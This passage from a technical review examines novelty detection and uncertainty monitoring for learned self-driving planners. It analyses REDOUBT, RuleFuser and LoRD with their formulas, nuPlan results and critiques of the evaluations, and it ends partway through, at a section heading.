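The variance score in robust imitative planning needs several trained models and rates one path at a time. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches a monitor to a single ordinary planner. One module estimates how unusual a scene is compared with the planner's training data, and a second predicts whether the planned path will cause a collision or leave the road. In tests on nuPlan, the monitor separated rare types of scene from common ones better than seven older detectors did. However, when its threshold was set to raise false alarms in 5% of familiar scenes, it missed more than half of the rare ones. The monitor also never changed what the car did.

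### Measuring how familiar a scene is

The planners in this study contain an encoder, a network that compresses the car's state, the other road users, static objects and the map into a list of numbers called an encoding. The remaining layers turn the encoding into several candidate paths, each with a score. A scene is probably unfamiliar if its encoding is far from those of all the training scenes.

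Wang and colleagues measure this with probability density, which is high where the training encodings crowd together and low where there are few. They estimate it with flow matching, a recent method for training generative models (models that produce new examples resembling their training data). It works as follows:

1. Draw a random starting point z₀ from a simple distribution whose density is known, and pair it with the encoding z₁ of a training scene.
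2. Move from z₀ to z₁ along a straight line while the time t runs from 0 to 1.
3. Train a network u to predict the velocity of this movement from the current position and the time.
4. Repeat with many pairs, until the network's velocities carry the whole simple distribution onto the distribution of training encodings.

To rate a new scene, REDOUBT starts at its encoding and follows the velocities backwards to the matching starting point. The log-likelihood of the scene is then:

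log p(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u(z_t) dt

The first term is the log-density of the starting point. The second corrects for the drop in density as neighbouring points move apart, and the divergence ∇·u measures how fast they do so.

Suppose an encoding is a single number, the simple distribution is a standard bell curve, and the flow doubles every number. An encoding of 0 comes from the starting point 0, which has a log-density of −0.92. Subtracting 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to correct for the doubling gives the scene a score of −1.61. An encoding of 6 comes from 3, which has a log-density of −5.42, so its scene scores −6.11 and is much less like the training data.

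REDOUBT replaces the single bell curve with an equally weighted mixture of several. This probably helps because the encodings of turns, queues and lane changes form separate clusters. A smooth flow that maps one bell curve to separate clusters has to leave thin bridges of density between them, and a novel scene on a bridge would look too familiar. The mixture raised the average AUROC from 75.5% to 82.1% in reactive traffic, but by less than a point in the other two test modes.

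The density can only reflect information that the encoder keeps, and training favors information that helps with planning in familiar scenes. If the encoder discards the feature that makes a new scene unfamiliar, the scene's encoding will resemble those of familiar scenes and receive a high likelihood. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but any detector that works on a planner's own encoding could have this blind spot.

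### Adding the planner's confidence

REDOUBT combines the log-likelihood with a measure of the planner's confidence in its candidate paths:

E_p = log Σ exp(pᵢ)

familiarity = λ · log p(z₁) + (1 − λ) · E_p

Here pᵢ is the planner's score for candidate i, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Both terms are first rescaled to a comparable range. A scene with low familiarity counts as novel, so the novelty score is the negative of the familiarity score.

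Wang and colleagues describe pᵢ as a probability, but the formula makes more sense if pᵢ is the raw score that the planner later converts into a probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so E_p would hardly vary if it were computed from them. Suppose a planner gives three candidate paths raw scores of 5, 5 and 5 at one junction, and 1, 1 and 1 at another. Each path has a probability of one third at both junctions, but E_p is 6.1 at the first, where all three paths score high, and 2.1 at the second, where all three score low. A detector that used the highest probability would treat the two junctions alike, and would probably raise an alarm at both.

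The two terms seem to fail in different scenes. For the PlanTF planner in non-reactive traffic, likelihood alone had an AUROC of 69.1% and confidence alone had 70.2%, but the combination reached 81.4%. Values of λ between 0.5 and 0.8 worked best. Wang and colleagues describe no separate set of scenes for choosing λ, and if they chose it on the test scenes, the reported results are slightly too good.

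### Predicting collisions and road departures

A planner can also fail in a scene it knows, so the second module examines the planned path. Its training labels come from geometry:

1. Make a map of the area around the car that gives, at every point, the distance to the nearest obstacle or to the edge of the drivable area.
2. Cover the car's outline with several circles of radius R.
3. At each future position on the planned path, read off the distance d from the centre of each circle.
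4. If d is smaller than R, the circle overlaps something it shouldn't, and it receives a penalty. For collisions, the penalty is exp(R − d) − 1. For leaving the road, it is R − d.
5. Add up the penalties of all the circles and average the total over the positions on the path.

For a circle with a radius of one metre whose centre is 0.4 metres outside the forbidden area, the road-departure penalty is 0.6 and the collision penalty is 0.82. If the centre is a metre inside the area (d = −1), the penalties are 2 and about 6.4. The collision penalty therefore grows much faster with depth, while a small drift over the road edge adds only a small penalty.

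If the average exceeds a threshold, the path gets the label "violation". A network then learns to predict these labels and how far the path will deviate from the human driver's. Wang and colleagues chose this indirect method because the planner doesn't act on its plans during training, so there are no simulated crashes to learn from.

During a drive, the module estimates the probabilities of a collision and of a road departure, and combines each with E_p in the same kind of weighted sum. The published formula appears to contain a sign error. It adds the planner's confidence to the probability of a violation, so a more confident planner would be rated as more dangerous. The experiments presumably reversed one of the signs, since including E_p improved the average predictions.

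### Which scenes count as unfamiliar

Wang and colleagues ranked nuPlan's 73 scenario types by frequency. They called scenes from the more common half (95% of the data) familiar and scenes from the rarer half (the other 5%) out of distribution.

Wang and colleagues trained four planners, GameFormer, PlanTF, PLUTO and PlanScope, on 300,000 scenarios of the common types. All four choose among several candidate paths, but they differ in training. For example, PLUTO also learns from artificially altered scenes, and PlanScope receives extra penalties for paths that come too close to obstacles. Wang and colleagues then froze the planners and trained the two REDOUBT modules on top, so adding REDOUBT can't change how a planner drives. The modules take 3 to 11 milliseconds of the 50 milliseconds available per decision to a planner that runs 20 times a second.

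The test set contains 19,685 scenarios of common and rare types, with 500 of each type, or all of them where nuPlan has fewer. Each planner ran them in nuPlan's open-loop, non-reactive and reactive modes.

### Results against seven other detectors

Four of the seven baselines use only the planner's scores for its candidate paths: the highest probability, the highest raw score, the entropy (how evenly the probability is spread) and an energy score of the same kind as E_p. The other three use the encoding's distance from the centre of the training encodings, its distance from the nearest ones, or its density under a mixture of bell curves. The last is the most similar to REDOUBT's first module and comes from *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023).

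The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, both in per cent and averaged over the four planners.

| Detector | Open loop | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 68.0 / 85.9 | 65.9 / 87.0 | 61.2 / 88.3 |
| Highest raw score | 68.7 / 77.9 | 68.8 / 78.5 | 66.7 / 80.1 |
| Entropy | 59.8 / 85.4 | 58.9 / 86.4 | 58.2 / 86.4 |
| Energy | 70.5 / 73.5 | 68.5 / 77.4 | 65.3 / 79.9 |
| Distance from centre | 73.4 / 78.7 | 74.7 / 73.5 | 73.6 / 74.7 |
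| Nearest neighbours | 75.7 / 76.9 | 75.1 / 76.8 | 75.7 / 74.4 |
| Mixture of bell curves | 74.0 / 80.1 | 75.5 / 75.5 | 75.7 / 75.9 |
| REDOUBT | 85.2 / 55.1 | 83.0 / 59.7 | 82.1 / 61.5 |

REDOUBT's AUROC is 6 to 9 points above the best baseline's in each mode. Its AUROC also varies less across planners and never falls below 80%, whereas some baselines are close to chance with GameFormer. The detectors that use only the planner's confidence are the weakest group, so a planner's confidence in its paths is a fairly poor indicator of whether it has trained on that kind of scene.

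The paper's tables give no error ranges, so differences of a point or two are hard to judge. A few baseline entries for individual planners also look like copying errors. For example, PLUTO's entropy results are identical to two decimal places in the non-reactive and reactive modes. Correcting them would probably not close a 6-point gap in the averages.

### How many alarms would be right

The rare types make up about 5% of nuPlan, so about 50 of every 1,000 scenes count as novel. At the reactive-mode FPR95 of 61.5%, the detector catches 38.5% of the novel scenes and falsely flags 5% of the familiar ones.

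| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 novel scenes | 19 | 31 |
| 950 familiar scenes | 48 | 902 |

REDOUBT catches 19 of the 50 novel scenes, and about 29% of its alarms are correct. With the same number of false alarms, the nearest-neighbour detector would catch about 13 novel scenes, and about 21% of its alarms would be correct. REDOUBT is clearly better, but a car that braked hard at every alarm would still brake mostly in ordinary traffic.

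If one scene in a thousand were novel, as might happen on a route the planner's developers had already covered well, REDOUBT would raise about 130 false alarms for every novel scene it detected.

### Is a rare type of scenario a novel scene?

All these numbers depend on the questionable assumption that rare scenario types are novel scenes. A type can be rare simply because its definition is narrow. The nuPlan labels come from database queries on simple measurements. Karnchanachari and colleagues define "behind long vehicle", for example, as following a vehicle more than 8 metres long, at a distance of 3 to 10 metres and almost directly behind it, so following a 7.9-metre vehicle does not count. Many types are also similar to each other. The documentation of Tactics2D, an open-source driving simulator, lists "stationary", "stationary in traffic" and "stationary at crosswalk" as separate types.

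Some nuPlan scenario types describe what the human driver did, such as changing lane or taking a bend with high sideways acceleration. An unusual manoeuvre on an ordinary road does not make the scene unfamiliar in the way an oddly shaped roundabout does.

A planner may also have trained on scenes very like the "novel" ones under another label. Karnchanachari and colleagues designed the queries to prioritise correct labels over finding every instance, so unlabelled instances can remain in the recordings.

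The surroundings aren't new either, because nuPlan's training and test recordings cover the same parts of the same four cities, without heavy rain or darkness. Wang and colleagues describe their split as similar to the one in *Shifts* (2021), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, but *Shifts* split its motion-prediction data by location and weather. Its training recordings came from Moscow in dry weather, and the shifted part of the final test came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and included rain or snow.

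Wang and colleagues' examples of novel scenes include a failure that involves a car driving through a pick-up and drop-off area. But this is one of the 14 scenario types used to grade the first public nuPlan challenge, and Karnchanachari and colleagues report that most routes in Las Vegas start or end in such areas. A planner trained on the common types has probably seen many of these areas in some form.

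The AUROC could be unfairly low if many scenes labeled "novel" are in fact familiar. If a third of the "novel" scenes were indistinguishable from common ones, a detector that perfectly separated the rest would reach an AUROC of about 83%, close to REDOUBT's results. But its FPR95 would be about 32%, whereas REDOUBT's is 55% to 61%. On this assumption, poor labels could explain some of REDOUBT's misses, but not all of them.

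A scene can also be difficult without being unfamiliar. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that the IDM planner, which uses no training data, scores 0.76 overall in reactive traffic but only 0.40 when starting a right turn and 0.38 when waiting for a pedestrian to cross. At least for a planner of this kind, those scenes are hard for reasons other than unfamiliarity.

### Predicting errors in closed loop and open loop

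The simulator records whether the car had an at-fault collision or left the drivable area, so the second module's results don't depend on the labels for novel scenes. The baseline is an energy score based on the planner's confidence. The table gives average AUROC in per cent.

| Event to predict | Traffic | Confidence only | REDOUBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | non-reactive | 59.9 | 72.7 |
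| At-fault collision | reactive | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| Road departure | non-reactive | 59.9 | 77.5 |
| Road departure | reactive | 67.1 | 79.5 |

REDOUBT was trained on geometric labels, so it is impressive that it predicts simulated collisions this well, but it is still far from a dependable warning. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of drives with a violation, REDOUBT in reactive traffic also raised an alarm in 58% of drives without a collision and 53% of drives without a road departure.

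REDOUBT compares its monitor with ensemble methods only in open loop, where the task is to predict how far each planned path will lie from the human one. It measures performance by the area under a retention curve, which shows how the average error falls as the planner's paths are replaced with the correct ones, starting with the path the monitor rates most uncertain. A better ranking makes the error fall faster at first, so the area is smaller. For instance, if four paths have errors of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 metres, replacing the worst one first lowers the average from 0.4 to 0.15 metres, while replacing one of the others lowers it only to 0.35. An oracle, which sorts by the true error, gives the smallest possible area.

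| Planner | Model averaging | Ensemble variance | REDOUBT | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| PLUTO | 0.370 | 0.350 | 0.297 | 0.277 |
| GameFormer | 0.324 | 0.313 | 0.299 | 0.273 |
| PlanScope | 0.367 | 0.338 | 0.296 | 0.279 |

The area depends on the size of the errors as well as their ranking (*Shifts 2.0*, 2022), so areas can be compared only within a row. REDOUBT beats the ensemble variance in all four rows and closes between a third and almost three quarters of the gap to the oracle. It has an advantage in this comparison because one of its outputs was trained to predict exactly this error, while the variance score measures only disagreement among the ensemble's members.

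This comparison measures how well each score predicts errors, so it doesn't show that REDOUBT is better than an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar scenes. The table of novelty detectors omits the ensemble's variance score. In a weather-prediction experiment in *Shifts*, measures of disagreement within an ensemble detected shifted data with an AUROC of 83% to 84%, while the ensemble's overall confidence reached about 66%. Confidence was slightly better at predicting errors. Ensemble variance might therefore detect unfamiliar scenes well even though it does worse than REDOUBT on retention curves. Testing both on the same nuPlan scenes would show which is the better detector.

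### The 90.5% recall figure

Wang and colleagues argue that a monitor should check both the scene and the plan, because either can cause trouble. Checking both gives four combinations, of which they count only one as safe. They tested the whole system in reactive traffic and measured recall, the share of unsafe scenarios in which at least one module raises an alarm. Average recall was 90.5%, and the last column of the table shows how many percentage points each combination contributed.

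| Scene | Plan | Verdict | Example | Recall points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | certain | safe | driving straight through a junction | – |
| familiar | uncertain | unsafe | a left turn in dense traffic that ends in a collision | 1.2 |
| novel | certain | unsafe | an overconfident turn across oncoming traffic | 10.7 |
| novel | uncertain | unsafe | leaving the drivable area at a drop-off point | 78.6 |

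The definition of "unsafe" includes every novel scene, even if the car drives through it without a violation. Novel scenes without a violation account for the 10.7 points in the third row. Calling them unsafe is a reasonable precaution before a drive, but afterwards we know that the planner handled them in simulation. Familiar scenes with uncertain plans, which a novelty detector would miss without the plan check, contribute only 1.2 points.

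A more serious problem is that the recall is reported without a false-alarm rate. A monitor that raised an alarm in every scene would have a recall of 100%. The first module's results allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the scores of familiar and novel scenes followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 82.1% would mean that a threshold with 5% false alarms catches about 36% of novel scenes. The actual figure is 38.5%, so the assumption fits fairly well. Under the same assumption, catching 90% of novel scenes with this module alone would mean raising an alarm in about half of the familiar ones. In the example of 1,000 scenes, that would be about 45 correct alarms and 470 false ones, so only 9% of alarms would be correct. The second module could improve on this, but its own results give little reason to expect a large improvement.

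The breakdown is hard to believe. The 78.6 points should be novel scenes in which a violation occurred, and novel scenes make up at most 98.8% of all unsafe scenes. At least about four fifths of the novel scenes would then have ended with a collision or a road departure. Imitation planners typically score 85 to 90 on nuPlan's usual non-reactive test, where either event normally reduces a scenario's score to zero. Rare scenario types may be harder, but failure on this scale would be a striking result, and Wang and colleagues don't discuss it. Perhaps "uncertain" here means that the second module raised an alarm, regardless of what the car did. If so, the recall partly measures the monitor against its own output.

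The comparison with the baselines is unclear too. The text gives a recall of 55.3% for estimating plan uncertainty alone and 65.7% for detecting novel scenes alone. In the table, however, 55.3% belongs to the Gaussian mixture, which the paper's other experiments use as a novelty detector, and 65.7% belongs to the energy score, the baseline for predicting violations. The labels are probably swapped in either the text or the table. Even with the correct labels, the size of REDOUBT's lead would mean little, because the paper gives no false-alarm rates for the baselines either.

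### An alarm without a response

REDOUBT raises an alarm but doesn't change the planned path, brake or hand over control. Wang and colleagues suggest that the alarm could trigger a fallback such as a manual takeover, and that engineers could collect the flagged scenes for further training. They tested neither idea, so the paper offers no evidence that a car drives more safely with REDOUBT. They also suggest that such monitoring could help prevent accidents like the March 2025 crash of a Xiaomi SU7, which killed three people. That would require a driver or fallback system to act on the alarm in time, which they did not test either.

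Wang and colleagues expect their method to flag more unsafe scenes than traditional methods, which they say raises the question of "how to balance sensitivity and specificity in decision making". For deployment, they suggest using the output as extra information for the car's existing systems, or switching the monitor on only in high-risk environments and in areas where unfamiliar scenes are frequent.

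Restricting the monitor to such areas would make its alarms much more reliable. If half of the scenes in an area were novel, the same threshold would raise about 193 correct alarms and 25 false ones per 1,000 scenes, so almost 90% of alarms would be correct. The car would need another way to detect that it had entered such an area, for example a map that marks roads missing from the training data.

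## RuleFuser: leaning on driving rules in an unfamiliar city

REDOUBT only flags unfamiliar scenes, whereas *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) uses its novelty estimate to help choose a path. It rates each candidate path by how well it obeys driving rules and how strongly the training data supports it. The rules are meant to take over from the training data when a scene is unfamiliar. Patrikar and colleagues trained RuleFuser in Boston and tested it in Singapore, then did the reverse. In both unfamiliar cities, its paths led to fewer collisions and road departures than those of the learned planner alone. However, the tests were open-loop, and part of the gain also appeared in the city where the planner had trained.

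### Turning driving rules into a prior

RuleFuser first generates a set of candidate paths, which are smooth curves from the car's current position to a range of possible end positions. Filos and colleagues tried a fixed list of 64 paths, but RuleFuser uses the car's state and the map to compute new ones for every scene.

The rule-based part rates the candidates by seven rules, in decreasing order of importance:

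1. Avoid collisions.
2. Stay within the drivable area.
3. Obey traffic lights.
4. Obey the speed limit.
5. Move forward.
6. Stay near the centre of the lane.
7. Stay aligned with the lane.

A path may break a less important rule to satisfy a more important one. Veer, Sharma and Pavone, in *Multi-Predictor Fusion*, the 2023 predecessor of RuleFuser, use a four-rule version and give a formula for the reward of a path under n rules:

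R = Σ (a^(n−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/n)

Here ρᵢ is positive if the path satisfies rule i and negative if it breaks the rule, step(ρᵢ) is 1 or 0 accordingly, and a is greater than 2. With seven rules and a = 3, avoiding a collision earns 2,187 points and satisfying all six other rules earns 1,092, so a path that collides can't make up the lost points by satisfying the other rules. The ρᵢ/n term mainly separates paths that satisfy the same rules.

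RuleFuser converts the rewards into probabilities p that add up to 1, then multiplies them by N_prior, a number the engineers choose, to get pseudo-counts. If N_prior is 100 and a path has a probability of 0.6, the path starts with 60 pseudo-counts, as if 60 drivers had already taken it. The pseudo-counts for all the paths form the prior, the planner's starting point before it uses the training data.

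### Adding evidence from the training data

The learned part estimates the evidence n for each path, which stands for the number of similar training examples in which the human driver took it. RuleFuser adds the two numbers for each path k:

βₖ = N_prior · pₖ + nₖ

probability of path k = βₖ / Σβ

This is Bayes' rule for counts, with a prior called a Dirichlet distribution. The result is a weighted average of the rules' probabilities and the learned ones, in which the rules have the weight

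w = N_prior / (N_prior + Σn)

As the total evidence shrinks, the weight of the rules approaches 1. The planner outputs the most probable path after the network slightly corrects its shape.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that N_prior is 100 and there are three candidate paths. Path A stays in the lane and drives slowly, path B stays in the lane at the speed people usually drive there, and path C cuts across the kerb. The rules give them 60, 35 and 5 pseudo-counts.

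| Scene | Evidence for A, B, C | Sum for A, B, C | Weight of the rules | Chosen path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100, 800, 0 | 160, 835, 5 | 10% | B |
| Unfamiliar | 2, 8, 40 | 62, 43, 45 | 67% | A |
| Unfamiliar, but rated as familiar | 20, 80, 400 | 80, 115, 405 | 17% | C |

In the unfamiliar scene, the learned model favors the kerb, but its total evidence is only 50, so the rules determine the plan. In the last row, the learned model has the same preferences but ten times the evidence, so the car would drive over the kerb. The method depends on the total evidence being right even when the learned preferences are wrong.

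No two traffic scenes match exactly, so the evidence can't be a real count. A network compresses each pair of scene and candidate path into a short list of numbers, called an encoding. A normalizing flow, which is a reversible network that serves the same purpose as the flow in REDOUBT, then estimates the probability density of that encoding. The evidence is this density multiplied by the number of training examples. The density can't be high everywhere, because it has to add up to 1 over all possible encodings. Training raises the density for the paths that human drivers took and penalises evidence for other paths, so unfamiliar combinations of scene and path should end up with little evidence.

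RuleFuser therefore detects novelty inside the planner, without a separate alarm or threshold, and needs no examples of unfamiliar scenes for training. Each candidate path has its own evidence value, so a low value can mean either that the scene is unfamiliar or that nobody would drive that way in a familiar scene. Only the total evidence over all the candidates indicates how familiar the scene is.

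Veer and colleagues combined a learned and a rule-based predictor of other vehicles' movements, giving more weight to whichever had recently been more accurate. Their method used no novelty estimate, so it can react only after one of the predictors has made a bad prediction, whereas RuleFuser can shift its weights at once.

### Boston and Singapore

Patrikar and colleagues trained their planner on nuPlan recordings from one city and tested it on held-out recordings from that city and on recordings from a second city. The cities differ in road geometry, traffic density and the side of the road people drive on. For each test scene, they compared the planner's three-second path with the human driver's and checked whether the planned path left the road or hit another vehicle moving as recorded. They list closed-loop testing as future work.

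The learned planner alone has the same network as RuleFuser but gives every candidate the same prior. Patrikar and colleagues tried 15 values of N_prior and chose the one with the best safety score on validation data from the training city, not the unfamiliar one. The safety score runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better. A collision counts for about 67 points and a road departure for about 33.

| Test city | Planner | Training city | Distance from human path (m) | Collisions (%) | Road departures (%) | Safety score |
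|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | rules alone | – | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| | learned alone | Singapore | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| | RuleFuser | Singapore | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| | learned alone | Boston | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| | RuleFuser | Boston | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Boston | rules alone | – | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| | learned alone | Boston | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
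| | RuleFuser | Boston | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| | learned alone | Singapore | 0.57 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| | RuleFuser | Singapore | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

RuleFuser's safety score was 58% better than the learned planner's when Singapore was the unfamiliar city and 19% better when Boston was. Patrikar and colleagues report the average, 38%, as their main result. But RuleFuser's paths were further from the human driver's than the learned planner's were, by 0.20 metres in Singapore and 0.28 metres in Boston.

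The rules account for almost all of RuleFuser's result in Singapore, scoring 0.25 on their own against RuleFuser's 0.23. The table has no error ranges, and a difference this small could be noise. Patrikar and colleagues stress that the Boston-trained RuleFuser is safer in Singapore than a learned planner trained there (0.23 against 0.31), but the rules alone are also safer than that planner.

The Boston result is better evidence that combining the rules with the learned planner helps. The rules alone are no safer there than the Singapore-trained planner (0.76 against 0.75), yet RuleFuser is safer, at 0.61. Falling back on the rules can't explain that improvement. More likely, the two parts make different mistakes, and a path that scores reasonably on both avoids some of each. If so, the combination should also help in familiar scenes, and it does. When tested in the city where it was trained,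 RuleFuser was safer than the learned planner by 7% in Boston and about 35% in Singapore. The gain was larger in both cities when they were unfamiliar, but its size depended more on the city than on familiarity.

Patrikar and colleagues had expected the rules to do better on collisions. They found that the rule-based part assumes every other vehicle keeps its current velocity. In one example, the car plans to pull forward too slowly, and the vehicle behind runs into it. The driver behind would probably have braked, but the vehicle's motion in the test is recorded, so it can't react. Some of the rules' collisions, and some of RuleFuser's advantage over them, may therefore come from the open-loop test.

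### Did the evidence fall?

The Boston-trained model's average total evidence fell 66%, from 10.4 million in Boston to 3.5 million in Singapore. The Singapore-trained model's average fell only 21%, from 1.07 million in Singapore to 0.85 million in Boston.

The evidence may have dropped only slightly from Singapore to Boston because the learned planner coped better in that direction, rather than because it failed to register the new city. The planner's distance from the human path rose by 30% when it moved from Singapore to Boston, and by 85% from Boston to Singapore. The evidence may therefore measure how well the training data prepares the planner for a scene, which is more useful than recognising the city. As Patrikar and colleagues point out, following a straight lane is much the same in both places. But two pairs of averages can't establish this. Patrikar and colleagues didn't compare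 the evidence in each scene with the learned planner's error there, or report an AUROC for the two cities, either of which would be a stronger test.

The distances in the table also show roughly how far RuleFuser moved towards the rules. In Boston, the Boston-trained version was 46% of the way from the learned planner's distance to the rules' distance, and in Singapore it was 63% of the way. For the Singapore-trained version, the figure rose only from 56% in Singapore to 60% in Boston. The rules had a large influence even in the familiar city, probably because Patrikar and colleagues chose N_prior for safety.

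The RuleFuser paper also compares RuleFuser with a mixture that gives the rules the same weight in every scene. Over a range of weights, RuleFuser was safer at the same distance from the human path. This is the most direct evidence that the novelty estimate itself helps. But the comparison pools the test data from both cities, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the unfamiliar city.

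A second experiment used RuleFuser to predict a vehicle's path without knowing its route. Its evidence fell by 72% between Boston and Singapore, more than in the planning test, but 0.51% of its most likely paths in Singapore still left the road, compared with 0.90% for the learned predictor and 0.01% for the rules. For RuleFuser to rely mainly on the rules, the evidence that remains after the drop must also be small compared with N_prior, which engineers have to set using familiar scenes.

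### What the method takes for granted

RuleFuser assumes that its rules hold in the new city. The seven rules refer to lanes and the drivable area, not to a side of the road, so driving on the left in Singapore depends on a map with correct lane directions. The rules' road-departure rate of 0.01% there suggests that relying on the map worked. Engineers would have to rewrite any rule that differs between countries, such as when a car may turn at a red light, but they could do so without retraining the learned part. Veer and colleagues count this as an advantage of keeping the rules separate.

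The assumption about other vehicles is a bigger problem. In Boston, where scenes averaged 11.26 neighbouring vehicles compared with 3.23 in Singapore, the rules alone led to more collisions than either learned planner. RuleFuser gives the rules more weight when a scene is unfamiliar, regardless of whether they work well there. Patrikar and colleagues suggest also considering past performance and how critical the situation is.

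The candidates must also include a safe path, and the prediction experiment gives some evidence that they usually do. The closest of RuleFuser's 20 most likely paths was on average 0.35 metres from the real one in Boston and 0.37 metres in Singapore, while its single most likely path was 0.54 metres away in Boston and 0.92 metres away in Singapore. A good path was usually available in both cities, but RuleFuser chose less well in Singapore, the unfamiliar one. If every candidate led to a collision, though, the rules would still assign the same total of pseudo-counts, and the car would follow one of the paths without raising an alarm.

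The planner also rates each candidate against the rules before the network corrects its shape, and RuleFuser describes no second check. A network trained in Boston could therefore move an acceptable path over a kerb in Singapore. The planner's low road-departure rate suggests this was rare.

Finally, the density estimate must not rate an unfamiliar scene as familiar. RuleFuser measures density on a learned encoding, so it could have the same blind spot as REDOUBT. The rules would then have too little weight to correct the learned model, as in the last row of the invented example.

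### The city swap as a test

Training in one city and testing in another has become a common way to study distribution shift. Companies face this problem when they expand their service, and researchers don't have to decide which scenes are novel. *CityGen* (2026) points out that the standard nuScenes split trains and tests on both Boston and Singapore. Its own benchmark instead trains on all the Singapore scenes, tests on all the Boston ones, and uses a model trained on both cities as an approximate upper bound. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tests transfer from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh.

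Unfamiliarity explains only part of the drop in performance between cities. The collision rate of the learned planner trained in Singapore rose from 0.39% there to 1.05% in Boston. But a learned planner trained in Boston had a rate of 0.76% in the same test, so more than half of the increase came from Boston being harder. Measuring this requires a planner trained in the test city, which Patrikar and colleagues included.

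Some parts of a city are also more unfamiliar to a planner than others. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the SparseDrive planner only on Boston scenes. Without adaptation, its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston, while in Singapore it was 0.10% in Queenstown, 0.45% in One-North and 0.51% in Holland Village. An average for Singapore would hide the roughly fivefold difference between Queenstown and Holland Village.

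Results from different studies are hard to compare even when the cities and planner match. *RoCA* (2025) reports an average path error of 0.544 metres for SparseDrive when it moves from Boston to Singapore, about half the error in each of the three districts above. The studies presumably differ in training or in how they average the error.

### Work since 2024

RuleFuser seems to have had little direct follow-up. Manas and Paschke (2025) include it in *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning*, a survey of methods that add traffic knowledge to learned models, but no follow-up appears to have tested it in closed loop.

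Combining rules with learning has done well in closed-loop tests. *Mosaic* (2026) notes that learned planners score substantially higher on a standard nuPlan test when they include a rule-based component. Other systems, such as *SAH-Drive*, switch between whole planners. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes a system that hands unfamiliar situations to a planner that reasons about traffic rules, and reports 89% fewer collisions than with the neural planner alone. That test, run in CARLA, covered only variations of one situation, in which vehicles run a red light. None of these results shows that weighting the rules by a density estimate makes a car safer.

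Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, give a reason to distrust open-loop gains in a new city. They trained a diffusion planner further on three nuPlan cities and tested it on the fourth. In Singapore, the planned paths' average sideways offset from the starting lane fell from 8.64 to 5.60 metres in open loop, which they counted as an improvement. But in reactive closed loop, the planner's score fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and its compliance with the drivable area fell from 0.97 to 0.76. The study involved no rules, and its offset measure is cruder than a comparison with a human path because a correct turn also increases the offset. RuleFuser's open-loop results could still be just as misleading about how the car would drive.

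Li and colleagues also took four versions of a planner, each specialised for a different area of Japan, and tested eight ways of choosing among them in three new areas. On average, none did better than always using the same version. Even a perfect choice for each scene would have reduced the average offset by only 0.9 metres, from almost 14 metres. This suggests that a fallback has to be a different kind of system from the planner it replaces, as RuleFuser's rules are.

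Three of RuleFuser's co-authors have since returned to weighting models by their observed errors. In *Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors*, Tong, Sharma and colleagues (2025) combine predictors trained in different cities and adjust how much weight each one gets as they observe what other vehicles do. The mixture matched or beat every single predictor, even on a dataset from outside those cities. This works for prediction because each forecast can be checked moments later against what the vehicle did, whereas a planner is never shown the path a human would have taken.

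The closest later design is in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026), where a learned gate gives more weight to a rule-based safety component as uncertainty rises. That component uses the raw observations, so errors in the learned model's representation of the scene don't affect it. But the design measures uncertainty by how widely the best candidate paths spread out, and this measure has the same weakness as EnDfuser's.

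## LoRD and Centaur: changing the planner for a new city or scene

RuleFuser reduces the learned planner's weight in unfamiliar scenes without changing it, while adaptation methods change the planner. AdaRIP adapted its planner during the drive, using demonstrations from an expert. Later methods learn from recordings made in the new city, from practice in a simulator, or from the planner's own recent output. Practice in a simulator has produced the largest gains so far. Ordinary retraining on recordings from a new city has made closed-loop driving there worse.

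### Retraining on recordings from the new city

The obvious way to prepare a planner for a new city is to fine-tune it, that is, to continue training it on human driving recorded there. This needs much less data than training from scratch, but the planner may get worse in the cities it was originally trained on. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting, and Filos and colleagues did not test for it.

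Diehl, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *LoRD*, tried to limit forgetting with a small addition to the network. LoRD stands for low-rank residual decoder. Their planner for nuPlan, DTPP, compresses the scene into an encoding z, and a decoder turns z into an output y, such as the predicted paths of other vehicles. DTPP then computes the cost of several candidate paths along the lanes and follows the cheapest. LoRD adds a correction to the decoder's output:

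new output = y + B·A·z

The matrix A shrinks the encoding z to a few numbers, and B expands them to the size of y. If z had 256 numbers and y had 160, a full correction matrix would need 40,960 parameters. If A shrank z to 8 numbers, A and B together would need 3,328. In the nuPlan test, LoRD increased the number of parameters by 0.09%. The correction starts at zero, so the planner initially drives exactly as before.

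The reasoning is that most of driving is the same everywhere, so a small correction should cover the differences while the original network keeps what it learned. However, the experiments trained the original parameters along with the correction, so engineers couldn't recover the old planner by removing the correction and would have to store a copy.

Diehl and colleagues also used multi-task fine-tuning, which mixes scenes from the old cities into the new training data.

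### Better paths, worse driving

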